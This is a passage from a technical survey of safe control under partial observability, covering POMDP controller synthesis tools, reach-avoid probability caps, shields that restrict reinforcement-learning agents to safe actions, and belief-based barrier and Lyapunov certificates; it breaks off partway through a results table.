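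Assuming that the agent sees the true state after the last explored step gives an upper bound on its probability of success. Suppose a robot is in one of two equally likely rooms that look the same, and pulling the wrong lever opens a trapdoor. If the robot could see which room it was in, it would survive with probability 1, so the bound is 1 before any pull is explored. Exploring a single pull lowers the bound to 0.5, because each lever is wrong in one of the rooms. No policy can therefore guarantee a higher probability of survival, however much memory it has.

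*Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) shows that PAYNT and Storm have difficulty with different problems. It gives two small examples in which the agent has to minimise its expected number of steps. In the first, always taking the same action is optimal and takes four steps on average. PAYNT finds this policy in under a second, but infinitely many beliefs are possible, and after exploring 1,000 of them Storm produces a controller that takes about 4.1 steps on average. The second example has only nine reachable beliefs, so Storm solves it easily, but PAYNT has to consider about 20 billion candidate controllers. It finds the best one after 105 calls to the model checker and needs 440 more to prove that no other controller with three memory states is better.

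Storm can also use PAYNT's controllers where it stops exploring, and PAYNT can use Storm's policies to guide its search. On a larger problem with a limit of 15 minutes, Storm alone found a controller that takes 18,870 steps on average, and PAYNT alone found one that takes 8,223. Starting from PAYNT's controller, Storm found one that takes 6,471. Alternating between the two programs produced an optimal controller, which takes 4,805.

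Winterer, Junges and colleagues (2017), in *Strategy Synthesis in POMDPs via Game-Based Abstractions*, merge all states that produce the same observation and let an opponent choose which of them the agent is in. A policy's probability of success against this opponent is a lower bound on its probability of success in the POMDP, where chance determines the state. This bound can be far too low. Even if the corridor robot returns to the lobby and enters the east corridor, the opponent can place it in the west one, so the bound is 0 although a controller with one bit of memory always succeeds. Adding the last distinct observation to the state solves this, because a robot that came from the lobby can only be in the east corridor.

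Winterer and colleagues designed the method for robots that know their own position but see moving obstacles only when they are nearby. They refine the game by recording where the robot last saw each obstacle. The method handled problems up to three orders of magnitude larger than existing POMDP tools could.

*Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* uses an SMT solver to find one sequence of actions and observations that leads to the goal within a bounded horizon. Working backwards from the last step, the method then tries to find an acceptable continuation for every other observation the agent might have made. If any of these observations has none, the method blocks the start of that sequence and uses the solver to find another.

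The limits apply to the belief on every branch, which is stricter than a limit on the overall probability. In the paper's example, a robot has to pick up a cup with probability above 0.8. Its left hand succeeds with probability 0.9 and its right hand with 0.85. But if the robot uses its left hand and the sensor then reports no cup, the probability that it holds the cup is at most 0.72. The method therefore chooses the right hand, which meets the limits after either sensor reading.

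In the largest test of a robot crossing a 24-cell kitchen within 20 steps, the solver had to check only about 120 of roughly 10²¹ possible plans. Its running time still grew exponentially with the number of obstacles, because the policy needs a branch for every observation.

### Learning a controller from a planner

CPLUS combines a planner without guarantees, an algorithm that learns automata, and a model checker. The planner, DESPOT, samples possible futures and suggests an action for a given history. The learning algorithm is a version of Dana Angluin's L\*, which reconstructs a finite automaton from the answers to queries about it. It keeps a table with a row for each history it has processed and a column for each continuation. Each entry holds the actions that DESPOT suggests along that continuation. Histories share a memory state exactly when their rows are identical.

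Chakraborty and colleagues demonstrate this on the four-by-three grid where the robot sees only the colour of its cell. The robot starts at the left end of the middle row, and its probability of staying safe for ever must exceed 0.7. Leaving the grid counts as unsafe.

At first the table has a row only for the empty history. DESPOT returns "right" for the starting colour, so the first controller has a single memory state and always moves right on that colour. The model checker rejects this controller because the robot leaves the grid if its first four moves all succeed. That run alone has probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, and the failure probability must be below 0.3.

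The learning algorithm uses the run to add a column in which the robot sees the same colour three more times. DESPOT outputs right, right, right at the start and right, right, up after one step. Since the rows differ, the controller needs separate memory states for these histories, although the robot sees the same colour in both. Completing the table gives the controller with four memory states. It brings the robot to a safe stretch with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the model checker accepts it.

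CPLUS is certain to finish if DESPOT's suggestions amount to a finite-memory policy that beats the threshold by some margin, but nobody can check this in advance. If DESPOT suggests the same actions as a rejected controller on every run in the counterexample, CPLUS has nothing to correct and reports failure, although a better policy may still exist.

A finite set of finite runs may not be enough to show that a controller never reaches its goal. For specifications that only require reaching a goal, Chakraborty and colleagues add a deadline and treat late arrival as an unsafe event. A controller that meets the deadline with probability above λ also reaches the goal with probability above λ when there is no deadline.

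The table shows selected results from a comparison of CPLUS with PAYNT and Storm, with a limit of 600 seconds per problem. One version of CPLUS took its suggestions from a policy that Storm had computed beforehand, instead of from DESPOT. "Memory" is the number of memory states in the controller. The last column gives the probability that Storm guaranteed on its own.

| Problem | Threshold | CPLUS with DESPOT | CPLUS with Storm | PAYNT | Storm alone |
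|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 0.99 | 78 s, memory 25 | 49 s, memory 24 | 1.4 s, memory 5 | 1.00 in 0.01 s |
| 50 steps right, then down | 0.99 | 139 s, memory 53 | 23 s, memory 53 | Not found | 1.00 in 1 s |
| Missing card, deck of 5 | 0.5 | 45 s, memory 118 | 16 s, memory 47 | Not found | 0.85 in 8 s |
| Duplicated card, deck of 3 | 0.5 | 12 s, memory 29 | 11 s, memory 21 | 0.03 s, memory 2 | 0.62 in 1 s |
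| Duplicated card, deck of 5 | 0.5 | Not found | Not found | Not found | 0.51 in 93 s |
| Cheese maze, unreliable moves | 0.8 | 8 s, memory 14 | 3 s, memory 12 | 0.01 s, memory 1 | 0.99 in 232 s |
| Refuel 6, 8 | 0.5 | 5 s, memory 3 | 1.5 s, memory 3 | 0.07 s, memory 1 | 0.72 in 289 s |
| Rocks 4 | 0.5 | 33 s, memory 12 | 16 s, memory 26 | 0.05 s, memory 1 | 1.00 in 7 s |

The times for CPLUS with Storm evidently exclude the time Storm took to compute its policy, since on Refuel that alone was 289 seconds.

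PAYNT is very fast when one or two memory states are enough, but it often fails when the controller has to count or remember several cards. CPLUS works better for large controllers. For a task that requires moving right 50 times and then down, it learned a controller with 53 memory states in two rounds. It slows down when there are many possible observations, because its table needs entries for all of them.

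The tests also included random grids in which a tenth of the cells are holes and the robot cannot tell the safe cells apart. Storm explored between 3 and 18 million beliefs on these grids but could guarantee only a probability of 0, because the simple controllers it used beyond those beliefs did not keep the robot safe. For a threshold of 0.5, CPLUS solved all five 5 by 5 grids, two 10 by 10 grids, one 15 by 15 grid and none of the 20 by 20 grids. PAYNT solved 19 of the 20 grids, each in about a hundredth of a second or less.

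In the reported problems, PAYNT or Storm also reached every threshold that CPLUS reached. CPLUS can, however, find compact controllers when PAYNT finds none. For the missing card in a deck of five, its controller needed 47 memory states, while Storm's analysis covered 919 beliefs. For the duplicated card in a deck of four, the figures were 108 memory states and 2,526 beliefs.

### Capping the probability of harm

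A designer who considers crashes worse than harmless failures to arrive can maximise the probability of reaching the goal while capping the probability of ever entering AVOID. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) study this problem for agents that see the full state in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*. They prove that such an agent may need memory to act optimally under the cap, although it needs none when there is no cap.

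Their example has a starting state, a goal and a harmful state. In the starting state the agent can wait, which changes nothing, or make an attempt. With probability 0.9 an attempt also changes nothing. Otherwise it ends the run, in the harmful state with probability β and at the goal with probability 1 − β.

A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities whenever it visits a state. If it makes attempts with any positive probability, the run eventually ends, and it ends in harm with probability β. If it never makes an attempt, the probability of harm is 0, so no stationary policy can produce a value between 0 and β. With β = 0.1 and a cap of 0.09 on the probability of harm, the only permitted stationary policy always waits and never reaches the goal.

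A lottery does much better. Before the run starts, the agent chooses at random either to keep making attempts until the run ends, with probability 0.9, or to wait for ever. The probability of harm is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which equals the cap, and the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With β = 0.01 and a cap of 0.0099, the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.98 using the lottery, but still never reaches it using a stationary policy. As β approaches 0, the gap between the two probabilities of reaching the goal approaches 1.

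Counting attempts also works. With β = 0.1, an agent that gives up after 21 attempts causes harm with probability 0.089 and reaches the goal with probability 0.80. The lottery needs only one bit of memory, to record the outcome of the draw. Omidi and colleagues show that the lottery idea works in general. They solve a linear program in polynomial time and turn its solution into an optimal policy that makes a single random switch between two stationary policies.

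However, the cap holds only before the draw. Once the agent has drawn "keep making attempts", its probability of causing harm is 0.1, which is above the cap. This is acceptable if the cap limits the average over a large fleet of robots, but not if every robot has to respect it throughout its run. A designer who wants the stricter guarantee has to impose the cap on every branch, as bounded-horizon constraint solving does, which rules out the lottery.

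The capped problem is also undecidable under partial observability, because with a cap of 1 it is the ordinary problem of maximising the probability of reaching the goal safely.

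## Shields: restricting a learning agent to safe actions

The methods so far produce a controller that makes every decision. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trying actions and collecting rewards, and at first it tries many actions at random. A robot that learns this way can learn to avoid stairs only by falling down them. A shield lets the agent keep learning but blocks every action that could take it out of a winning region.

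### From a winning region to a shield

Let W be a productive set of supports, as defined earlier. In support B, the shield permits the actions

ν(B) = {a : every support that a can lead to from B is in W}

At each step, the program updates the support from the last action and observation, computes ν(B), and lets the agent choose an action from this set using its current policy. The program doesn't need ν written out in advance, because it stores W and looks up where each action could lead.

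In the cheese maze, for example, every support that contains neither cell 9 nor cell 11 is winning, and a robot can enter those two cells only by going south from cell 6 or 8. The shield therefore blocks only southward moves when the robot might be in cell 6 or 8. Without a shield, a robot that starts in cell 6 or 8 and moves at random finds the cheese 12.5% of the time and otherwise ends in cell 9 or 11. With the shield, the same robot always reaches the cheese, taking 37 moves on average, whereas the best policy needs five.

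A rule such as ν, which assigns each support a set of actions instead of a single action, is a permissive policy. It represents every policy that chooses only from these sets, so the designer need not know which of these policies the agent will learn. Like the winning region, the shield can be computed from the transition graph alone, and its guarantee depends on that graph being correct.

### Safety for every policy, arrival only for fair ones

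*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* states two separate theorems about agents that start in a winning support and obey the shield:

- **Avoidance.** Every policy that obeys the shield avoids AVOID.
- **Arrival.** Every fair policy that obeys the shield also reaches REACH almost surely.

The first theorem holds however the agent chooses among the permitted actions, even if its policy is random, half-trained or designed to cause harm. This is because the agent starts in W, every permitted action leads to another support in W, and no support in W contains an AVOID state.

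The second theorem requires fairness because a shield cannot make an agent move towards its goal. In the cheese maze, a robot that always goes north in the arms and south in the corners obeys the shield but moves between cells 1 and 6 forever, so it never finds the cheese.

A fair policy cannot get stuck like this. There are finitely many pairs of support and true state, so a run that never reaches REACH must visit some pair infinitely often. A fair policy takes every permitted action there infinitely often, and each possible outcome has a fixed positive probability, so almost surely each outcome also recurs infinitely often. The same argument applies to each following pair on the path of permitted actions that leads to REACH, so the run almost surely reaches it.

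For this proof to work, the policy has to be fair in each true state, not just in each support. Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms that look alike, each with buttons A and B. In the first room, A opens the exit with probability one half, and in the second room B does. Any press that fails to open the exit moves the robot to the other room. The support always contains both rooms, and every press is safe. A robot that alternates between A and B, starting with A, gets out if it starts in the first room. If it starts in the second, it presses the wrong button every time and never gets out, even though it presses both buttons infinitely often in the same support.

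The agent cannot see its true state, so it cannot check this condition directly. It can still satisfy the condition by choosing actions at random, giving each permitted action at least some fixed probability. Positive probabilities are not enough if they shrink too quickly. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/2ⁿ at step n makes only one exploratory choice on average, however long it runs.

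Learning agents usually explore at random during training, so they can meet the fairness premise then, but many stop exploring when training ends. Scarbro and Mangal, for instance, trained agents whose exploration rate fell by 0.5% per episode, with a minimum of 0.01, and set it to zero for the evaluation. Such an agent always takes the action it rates highest, so the avoidance theorem still applies to it but the arrival theorem may not. A designer can keep a small exploration rate after training. If the robot that moves between cells 1 and 6 chooses at random 1% of the time, and otherwise knows the way from cell 2, it leaves the loop after about 400 moves on average. If the trained policy has finite memory, the designer can instead treat it as a finite-state controller and use a model checker to test whether it arrives.

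Even if a policy is fair, there is no limit on how many steps it may take to reach the goal. Suppose a robot has to pass ten junctions to reach its goal, each with two permitted exits, one leading onward and the other back to the start. A robot that chooses at random reaches the goal almost surely, but it takes 2,046 steps on average and has only about a 4% chance of getting there within 100. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* notes that shields can also enforce a limit on the number of steps.

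### Learning with a shield, and without it afterwards

The researchers who proved these theorems tested shields on the smaller versions of the six grid problems described earlier: Rocks, Refuel, Evade, Avoid, Intercept and Obstacle. They used five learning algorithms. REINFORCE makes the actions of successful episodes more likely. DQN and its variant DDQN estimate the long-term value of each action. PPO limits how far each update can change the policy, and the version of SAC in the study had a memory for past observations. REINFORCE trained for 5,000 episodes and the others for 100,000 steps. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps, or 350 in Evade.

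The table shows how often REINFORCE violated the specification, averaged over the six domains. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent violated the specification in 63% of its training episodes and continued to violate it after training. The zeros in the second row were guaranteed, because the agents trained on the same models the researchers had used to compute the shields. They confirm that the software works but are not independent evidence that shields are safe on a real robot.

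The researchers removed the shield because a designer may find it too restrictive or may want to analyse the trained policy on its own. They kept it on for the first 1,000 episodes. When they then removed it suddenly, the agent violated the specification in about 47% of the remaining 4,000. It had never tried the blocked actions, so it had not learned that they were bad. When they removed the shield gradually, they lowered the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. The agent then received a few penalties at a time while the shield still blocked most of its mistakes.

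The count of 27 is low in part because the shield was still partly active. The five violations after learning are better evidence that the agent had learned to act safely on its own. If that count also covers 5,000 episodes, the rate is one in a thousand, which is good for a learned policy but no longer a guarantee. The averages also don't show whether the remaining violations all came from one domain.

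Shields also sped up learning. In these problems the agent earns a reward only at the end, so an agent that crashes early learns little. In Obstacle, a random agent crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but reached the goal after about 47 with one. When the agent could see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in every domain even without a shield, so the difficulty came mainly from the hidden state.

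In Obstacle, a shielded agent that received only the observation did much better than an unshielded agent that also received the belief support and the list of actions the shield would have permitted. An agent that knows the support can still take risky actions. In one run, a DQN agent estimated the value of going south at 784 and of going west at 733, although going south would hit an obstacle from some of the cells it might have been in. It went south and collided, incurring a penalty of 1,000.

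In Evade, the shield helped much less. A random agent reached the goal about 1% of the time without a shield and only 8% of the time with one, although by the arrival theorem a shielded agent would reach it almost surely if episodes never ended. The shield rarely restricted the agent, and the collisions it prevented were so unlikely that they hardly affected the average reward.

A shield can lower the reward. In Refuel, the rover has to rely on favourable random movements to reach the goal before its fuel runs out. The shield sends it back to recharge whenever it might run out, so it may need several attempts. When the researchers made the episodes very short, an unshielded agent did better because it took the risk and often arrived in under 13 steps, while the shielded agent never had time to arrive. The disadvantage disappeared as the episodes got longer.

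### Shields inside a planner

An agent can also plan as it goes, by simulating possible futures before each action. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds shields to POMCP, a widely used planner of this kind. POMCP represents the belief as a collection of sample states, called particles. In each simulation it picks a particle, tries a sequence of actions and records the reward. After many simulations it takes the action with the highest average reward.

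The simplest way to add a shield is to remove unsafe actions only from the agent's next step. The planner's simulations can still use unsafe actions after that step, so it may overrate a route that the shield will later block. The alternative is to apply the shield to every simulated step, so that the planner compares only routes the agent could follow to the end.

Sheng and colleagues also compared centralised shields, which come from a winning region for the whole model, with factored shields, which come from separate regions for its parts. In the table, "next step" and "all steps" are the two ways of applying the shield. The numbers are average rewards over ten runs, and reaching the goal earns 1,000. The brackets show how often the unshielded planner visited unsafe states. The shielded planners never visited any. A dash means computing the region took more than an hour.

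| Problem | States | No shield | Centralised, next step | Centralised, all steps | Factored, next step | Factored, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 8 | 65 | 972 (2.0) | 977 | 980 | 963 | 980 |
| Refuel 6, 8 | 272 | 861 (20.4) | 796 | 940 | 913 | 918 |
| Refuel 9, 6 | 470 | 742 (40.0) | −262 | 905 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel 12, 8 | 1,081 | −199 (192.1) | – | – | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks 6, 3 | 4,157 | 1,001 (0.7) | 493 | 1,021 | 841 | 1,062 |
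| Rocks 8, 4 | 37,000 | 1,013 (0.5) | – | – | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocks 9, 6 | 1.2 million | 1,008 (1.9) | – | – | −119 | 540 |

Applying the shield only to the next step sometimes led to very low rewards, and an average of −262 suggests that most runs never reached the goal. This illustrates the gap between the two theorems. The robot stays safe, but it may keep heading for a blocked shortcut because its planner always takes the action with the highest estimate. Applying the shield to every simulated step gave a higher reward in every row, and planning took less than 1.5 seconds per step.

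The comparison with the unshielded planner is weaker evidence, because the planner's rewards did little to discourage unsafe behaviour. In Obstacle, the penalty for a collision was 5, while the reward for reaching the goal was 1,000. A harsher penalty would probably have reduced the number of unsafe visits, but it could not have guaranteed zero.

The particles also weaken the guarantee. If a state has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the planner draws 10,000 independent particles, it misses that state 37% of the time. The program then checks a set that lacks this state and may permit an unsafe action. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on a large number of particles. Tracking the exact support alongside the particles would remove the risk.

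### Joining shields for parts of a model

A factored shield divides the model into parts, such as the rooms of a building. Each part also includes its exit cells, which are the cells just outside it that the robot can enter in one move. Within that part's model, the run ends when the robot enters an exit cell. Sheng and colleagues start with the room that contains the goal and compute its winning region. In each neighbouring room, they count an exit cell as a goal if it lies in the winning region of the room beyond. They then compute the neighbour's winning region and repeat until nothing changes.

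This can miss winning supports. In one of their examples, a robot stands just inside the second of two rooms, where the only safe move is back into the first. Each move overshoots by one cell with probability 0.2. When the robot returns to the second room, it usually lands in the same cell, but sometimes it overshoots into the next one, from which it can go on to the goal. Repeating these moves gets it to the goal almost surely, so the centralised region contains its cell. The factored method never adds the cell, because each room's region can include the robot's position only after the other room's region does. The search with shortcuts got stuck on a similar circular dependency in the example of the robot at the two levers.

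In their 2025 paper on compositional shields, Carr and colleagues compute a shield for each part and permit an action only if every local shield permits it. Their proof that the robot never enters AVOID has three main requirements:

- Every state belongs to at least one part.
- Each part's set of starting states includes all the real starting states that lie in it.
- The local sets of possible states, taken together, equal the support for the whole model.

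The theorem covers only avoidance. Guaranteeing arrival takes more, because the robot can get stuck at the border between two rooms. Suppose an exit from the first room leads to a ledge on which every move might end in a fall. The ledge is not in AVOID, and the first room's model ends the run there, so a shield that enforces only avoidance lets the robot step onto it. The second room's shield then has no action to permit. The theorem still holds because no permitted run enters AVOID, but a real robot on the ledge would still have to act.

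Carr and colleagues deal with this by adding the cells from which the robot can enter a part to that part's starting states. If the search finds a policy that wins from all these states together, the robot can safely arrive in any of them, because every non-empty subset of a winning support is winning. If it finds none, the neighbouring shield should not treat the exit into that part as a goal.

Another problem arises when the robot doesn't know which side of a border it is on, because each local shield considers only the possible states on its own side. Suppose L and R from the two-door problem belong to different parts. The first shield considers only L and permits listening and opening the right door. The second considers only R and permits listening and opening the left door. The joint shield therefore permits only listening, which is safe, but with ordinary signals the agent will listen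 for ever. Both local supports are winning but their union is losing, so a proof of arrival would have to check the whole support.

Carr and colleagues' own figures show a much smaller increase in model size than the hundredfold one they claim:

| Domain | Largest model with a centralised shield | Largest model of stated size with a compositional shield | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 257 states | 401 states | 1.6 |
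| Refuel | 1,201 states | 4,609 states | 3.8 |
| Evade | 10,368 states | 16,391 states | 1.6 |
| Intercept | 9,690 states | 49,235 states | 5.1 |

They also computed a compositional shield for Evade on a 16 by 16 grid, but do not report the size of the whole model. If the number of states grows with the fourth power of the side length, as the number of joint positions of two robots does, the model would have between 110,000 and 170,000 states, 10 to 16 times as many as the largest Evade model with a centralised shield. They do not report the increase in the number of supports either, which could well be more than a hundredfold. In 2023, Sheng and colleagues had already computed factored shields for a model with 1.2 million states, although for a different problem.

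The method saves time on most models that both approaches can handle. For Intercept on a 10 by 10 grid, it took 450 seconds instead of 1,861, and for Obstacle on a 10 by 10 grid, it took 55 seconds instead of 598. Agents with compositional shields committed no violations. During learning, they reached the goal in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a centralised shield. After learning, both kinds of agent reached the goal in 95% of runs.

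### The cost of blocking too much

A shield based on supports treats a state with probability 0.49 the same as one with probability 0.0001. Scarbro and Mangal measured the effect of this on four problems with unreliable perception. In a model of a taxiing aircraft that follows the centre line of a runway by camera, no support was winning, so the shield blocked almost every run at the first step. In their version of Obstacle, where 50 states share three observations, 98 to 99% of runs got stuck because the shield permitted no further action. On a modified Refuel problem, there were too many supports to compute the shield.

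The same kind of shield worked well for balancing a pole on a cart, where each observation almost reveals the state. There, 97 to 99% of runs finished safely. In Obstacle, a shield that instead tracked probabilities blocked less but was also less safe. At its most cautious setting, 52% of runs got stuck and 16% failed.

Shields can also be too restrictive for agents that observe the full state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) includes a model of a slippery corridor of 15 cells with a pit, in which an agent trained only for reward falls into the pit with probability 0.125. If the designer accepts a risk of 0.2, this agent needs no correction. A strict shield, which rules out any risk, permitted only 2% of its choices, while the paper's shield for the 0.2 threshold permitted 97%. In a model of a battery-powered device, by contrast, the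 strict shield permitted 77% of the choices of an agent trained only for reward and 98% of those of a cautious one.

Heck and colleagues prove that, for probability thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, there is in general no shield that enforces the threshold and permits every policy that meets it. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and in each room it can choose a safe action or one that certainly causes harm. With a threshold of 0.5, a policy may choose the harmful action in either room, but not in both. The shield's decision can depend only on the room the agent is actually in. If the shield permits the harmful action in both rooms, an agent can cause harm with probability 1. If it blocks the action in one room, it interferes with a policy that meets the threshold by choosing harm only in that room.

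*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having the agent divide up its permitted risk in advance. In the example, the agent starts with a risk budget of 0.5 and can assign a budget of 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, which average 0.5. These budgets determine what the agent may do in each room, so the shield can permit every safe policy and no unsafe one. The method also covers models with uncertain transition probabilities, but like Heck and colleagues' method, it requires the agent to see the state.

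With several robots, a shield can also be too strict because each robot has to be safe whatever the others do. If two robots stand on either side of a free cell, either of them may enter it, but not both. When they can't communicate, the shield has to give the cell to one robot in advance or forbid it to both. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) compares two shields for robots that move at random and have to reach their targets without colliding. The stricter shield permits only actions that are safe in all the situations it considers together, so the robots often have to stay put. The other uses the robots' observations to separate these situations and permits more actions in each.

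When two robots on a 4 by 4 grid could see two cells in each direction, both shields prevented all collisions, compared with a collision rate of 73% without a shield. But both robots reached their targets in only 5% of runs under the strict shield, compared with 27% without a shield and 93% under the more permissive shield. When the robots could see nothing around them, the permissive shield still prevented all collisions, but in 33% of runs it reached a point where it could not guarantee that any action was safe, and the success rate fell to 30%.

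## Continuous states: certificates computed on beliefs

The winning regions and shields described so far are lists of supports, which a program can compute only for a model with finitely many states. A real robot's position and velocity are continuous. Dividing their ranges into cells doesn't help much. A robot in a plane has two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates, so 100 cells per dimension make 100 million cells, and the number of supports is exponential in the number of cells. Hoshino and Nakahira note that even for agents that see the state, grid methods rarely get beyond four or five dimensions.

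Supports would fail even on a finer grid, because models of continuous motion usually include Brownian noise, a random jitter with no upper limit. If the robot's motors have limited power, this noise could carry it almost anywhere within a moment. Every support then soon contains an unsafe state, so no support is winning, and the designer has to settle for a probability below one.

Control engineers replace the list with a certificate, a function whose values prove the property. For avoidance, they use a barrier function. Suppose there is a wall at x = 10, and let h(x) = 10 − x be the distance to it in metres. The controller must keep h from shrinking faster than h metres per second. A robot two metres from the wall may approach at up to 2 m/s, and one ten centimetres away at up to 0.1 m/s, so without noise the robot never reaches the wall. Checking this rule requires evaluating one inequality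 at the current state, however many states there are.

A Lyapunov function does the same for progress. It is positive outside the goal and falls at every step. If it falls by at least a fixed amount each time, the system reaches the goal after finitely many steps.

### When the state is visible

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, combine both ideas in one function V for systems with random disturbances. To prove a success probability of at least p, V must meet four conditions:

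- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), each step lowers V on average by at least some fixed ε > 0.

For p = 0.95, V starts at no more than 1 and is at least 20 in unsafe states. Because V is non-negative and falls on average, it can climb from 1 to 20 with probability at most 1/20; otherwise its average would exceed 1. V also cannot keep falling by ε on average forever, so the run must eventually reach either the goal or an unsafe state. It therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least 0.95.

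Suppose a robot on a ledge is two steps from its goal and three steps from a drop on the other side. Each move takes it towards the goal with probability 0.9 and towards the drop with probability 0.1. Let V = 3ⁱ/9 when the robot is i steps from the goal. V is 1 at the start and 27 at the drop, and each move multiplies it on average by 0.9/3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. The robot therefore falls with probability at most 1/27, or 3.7%. The true probability is 0.14%. A certificate gives only a lower bound on success, and how tight the bound is depends on the function. With powers of 8 instead of 3, the bound on falling is 1/512, or 0.2%.

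Žikelić and colleagues train neural networks to serve as V and as the controller. In *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) search among polynomials instead, which makes the search a convex optimisation problem. Their tighter version uses a separate function for each number of remaining steps. They also propose a single function for all times, but their conditions for it do not require progress towards the goal. If a robot stands still in a safe place away from its goal, a function that is 1 there and falls to 0 at the unsafe states meets every condition. Their theorem would then guarantee that the robot reaches its goal with certainty.

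All these conditions compare the value in a state with the average value after the action chosen for that state. A robot that cannot see its state has to choose one action for all the states it may be in. For the corridor robot, turning left lowers V in the east corridor and raises it in the west one. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) applies the barrier function to an estimate of the state, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) instead defines the certificates on the belief itself.

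### From particles to a probability

Vahs and colleagues represent the belief with particles, as the planner POMCP does. Between measurements, every particle moves under the same control input but with its own random noise. When a measurement arrives, the program weights each particle by how well it fits the reading and draws a new set in proportion to the weights. The coordinates of all the particles form one vector with more than 10,000 entries, and the certificates are functions of this vector.

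The controller has to meet two conditions:

reach: at some time t, Pr(robot is in the goal at t) ≥ 1 − δ_g

avoid: Pr(robot stays out of the unsafe states throughout [0, T]) ≥ 1 − δ_a

The reach condition requires the robot's belief to assign high probability to the goal at some single time, so a high probability of ever reaching the goal is not enough. A robot that circles a loop from an unknown starting point and spends a tenth of its time in the goal is certain to pass through it, but the probability that it is there at any given moment is only 0.1. The condition also sets no deadline, so the robot may meet it only after T, when the avoid guarantee has expired. If the robot meets it before T, the probability of failing on either count is at most the sum of the two risks. With δ_g = 0.01 and δ_a = 0.05, it succeeds on both with probability at least 0.94.

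To get such probabilities from a finite set of particles, Vahs and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that works for any distribution. Suppose someone draws 19 numbers independently from an unknown distribution and then a twentieth from the same one. The last number is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it is the largest with probability 1/20. The largest of the first 19 is therefore an upper bound that holds with probability 95%. In general, for k numbers and a permitted risk δ, the bound is the number with rank

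⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, counting from the smallest.

This requires k ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, which means 19 numbers for a risk of 5% and 99 for a risk of 1%.

Here the particles are the numbers already drawn and the robot's true state is the extra one. To measure uncertainty about the robot's position, the program ranks the particles by their distance from the mean. The distance at the required rank is the radius of a ball that contains the robot with, say, 99% probability. The robot counts as localised once this radius is at most ε, which the designer chooses so that the ball fits inside the goal. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, would not work here because it depends only on the number of particles when they have equal weight. For example, 2,000 such particles have an entropy of 7.6 whether they fill the room or sit on one spot.

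### Three controllers in layers

A simple reference controller treats the mean of the particles as the robot's position and steers it towards the goal. The second layer changes this input as little as possible to ensure that the robot gathers information. It uses a belief Lyapunov function W, which is positive until the robot is localised. In the finite-time version, each measurement must reduce W by at least η on average, or to zero if W is less than η. The average number of measurements the robot needs to localise itself is then at most W/η, rounded up.

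Nobody can write down such a function by hand for a vector with 10,000 entries, so Vahs and colleagues obtain it by reinforcement learning. Every step before localisation costs the agent 1 plus the amount by which the radius exceeds ε. W is the expected discounted cost still to come under the best policy, so it equals the cost of the next step plus γ times the average W after it. As each step costs at least 1,

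average W after the step ≤ (W − 1)/γ.

With γ = 0.99, a value of 50 falls to 49.5 or less. At W = 100 the right-hand side is also 100, so the proof covers only beliefs with W below 100.

The third layer is the safety filter. It uses the reciprocal 1/h, which grows without limit as a particle approaches the unsafe set. The simpler rule from the wall example fails under Brownian noise, as So, Clark and Fan (2023) showed in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*. A particle that merely jitters satisfies that rule on average, yet sooner or later it crosses the boundary. For the reciprocal form, So and colleagues supplied a new proof that the system stays safe with probability one. The filter works as follows:

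1. For each particle, record the smallest value of h since the last measurement.
2. Rank the particles from safest to least safe, and keep the first ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ of the N particles.
3. Find the input closest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier condition for every particle kept.

With δ = 0.01, the filter keeps 991 of 1,000 particles. Each barrier condition is a linear inequality in the control input, so step 3 is a quadratic program, which solvers can handle fast enough for real-time control. If all the kept particles stay safe, conformal prediction gives a probability of at least 99% that the robot stays safe until the next measurement.

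### Simulations and a floating robot

In the Lightdark task, a robot on a line starts anywhere between −10 and 10. It has to come within 1 of the origin without reaching 10, but its sensor is most accurate at the edge of the unsafe area. In the Antenna task, a robot in a plane measures only its distance from an antenna. Vahs and colleagues ran each task 100 times. They compared their method with versions that used only parts of it and with two tree-search planners, CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, which maximise reward under a limit on expected cost. The table shows the share of runs that reached the goal, stayed safe, and did both.

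| Controller | Lightdark: reach | Avoid | Both | Antenna: reach | Avoid | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW, time step 1 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.40 | – | – | – |
| CPOMCPOW, time step 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
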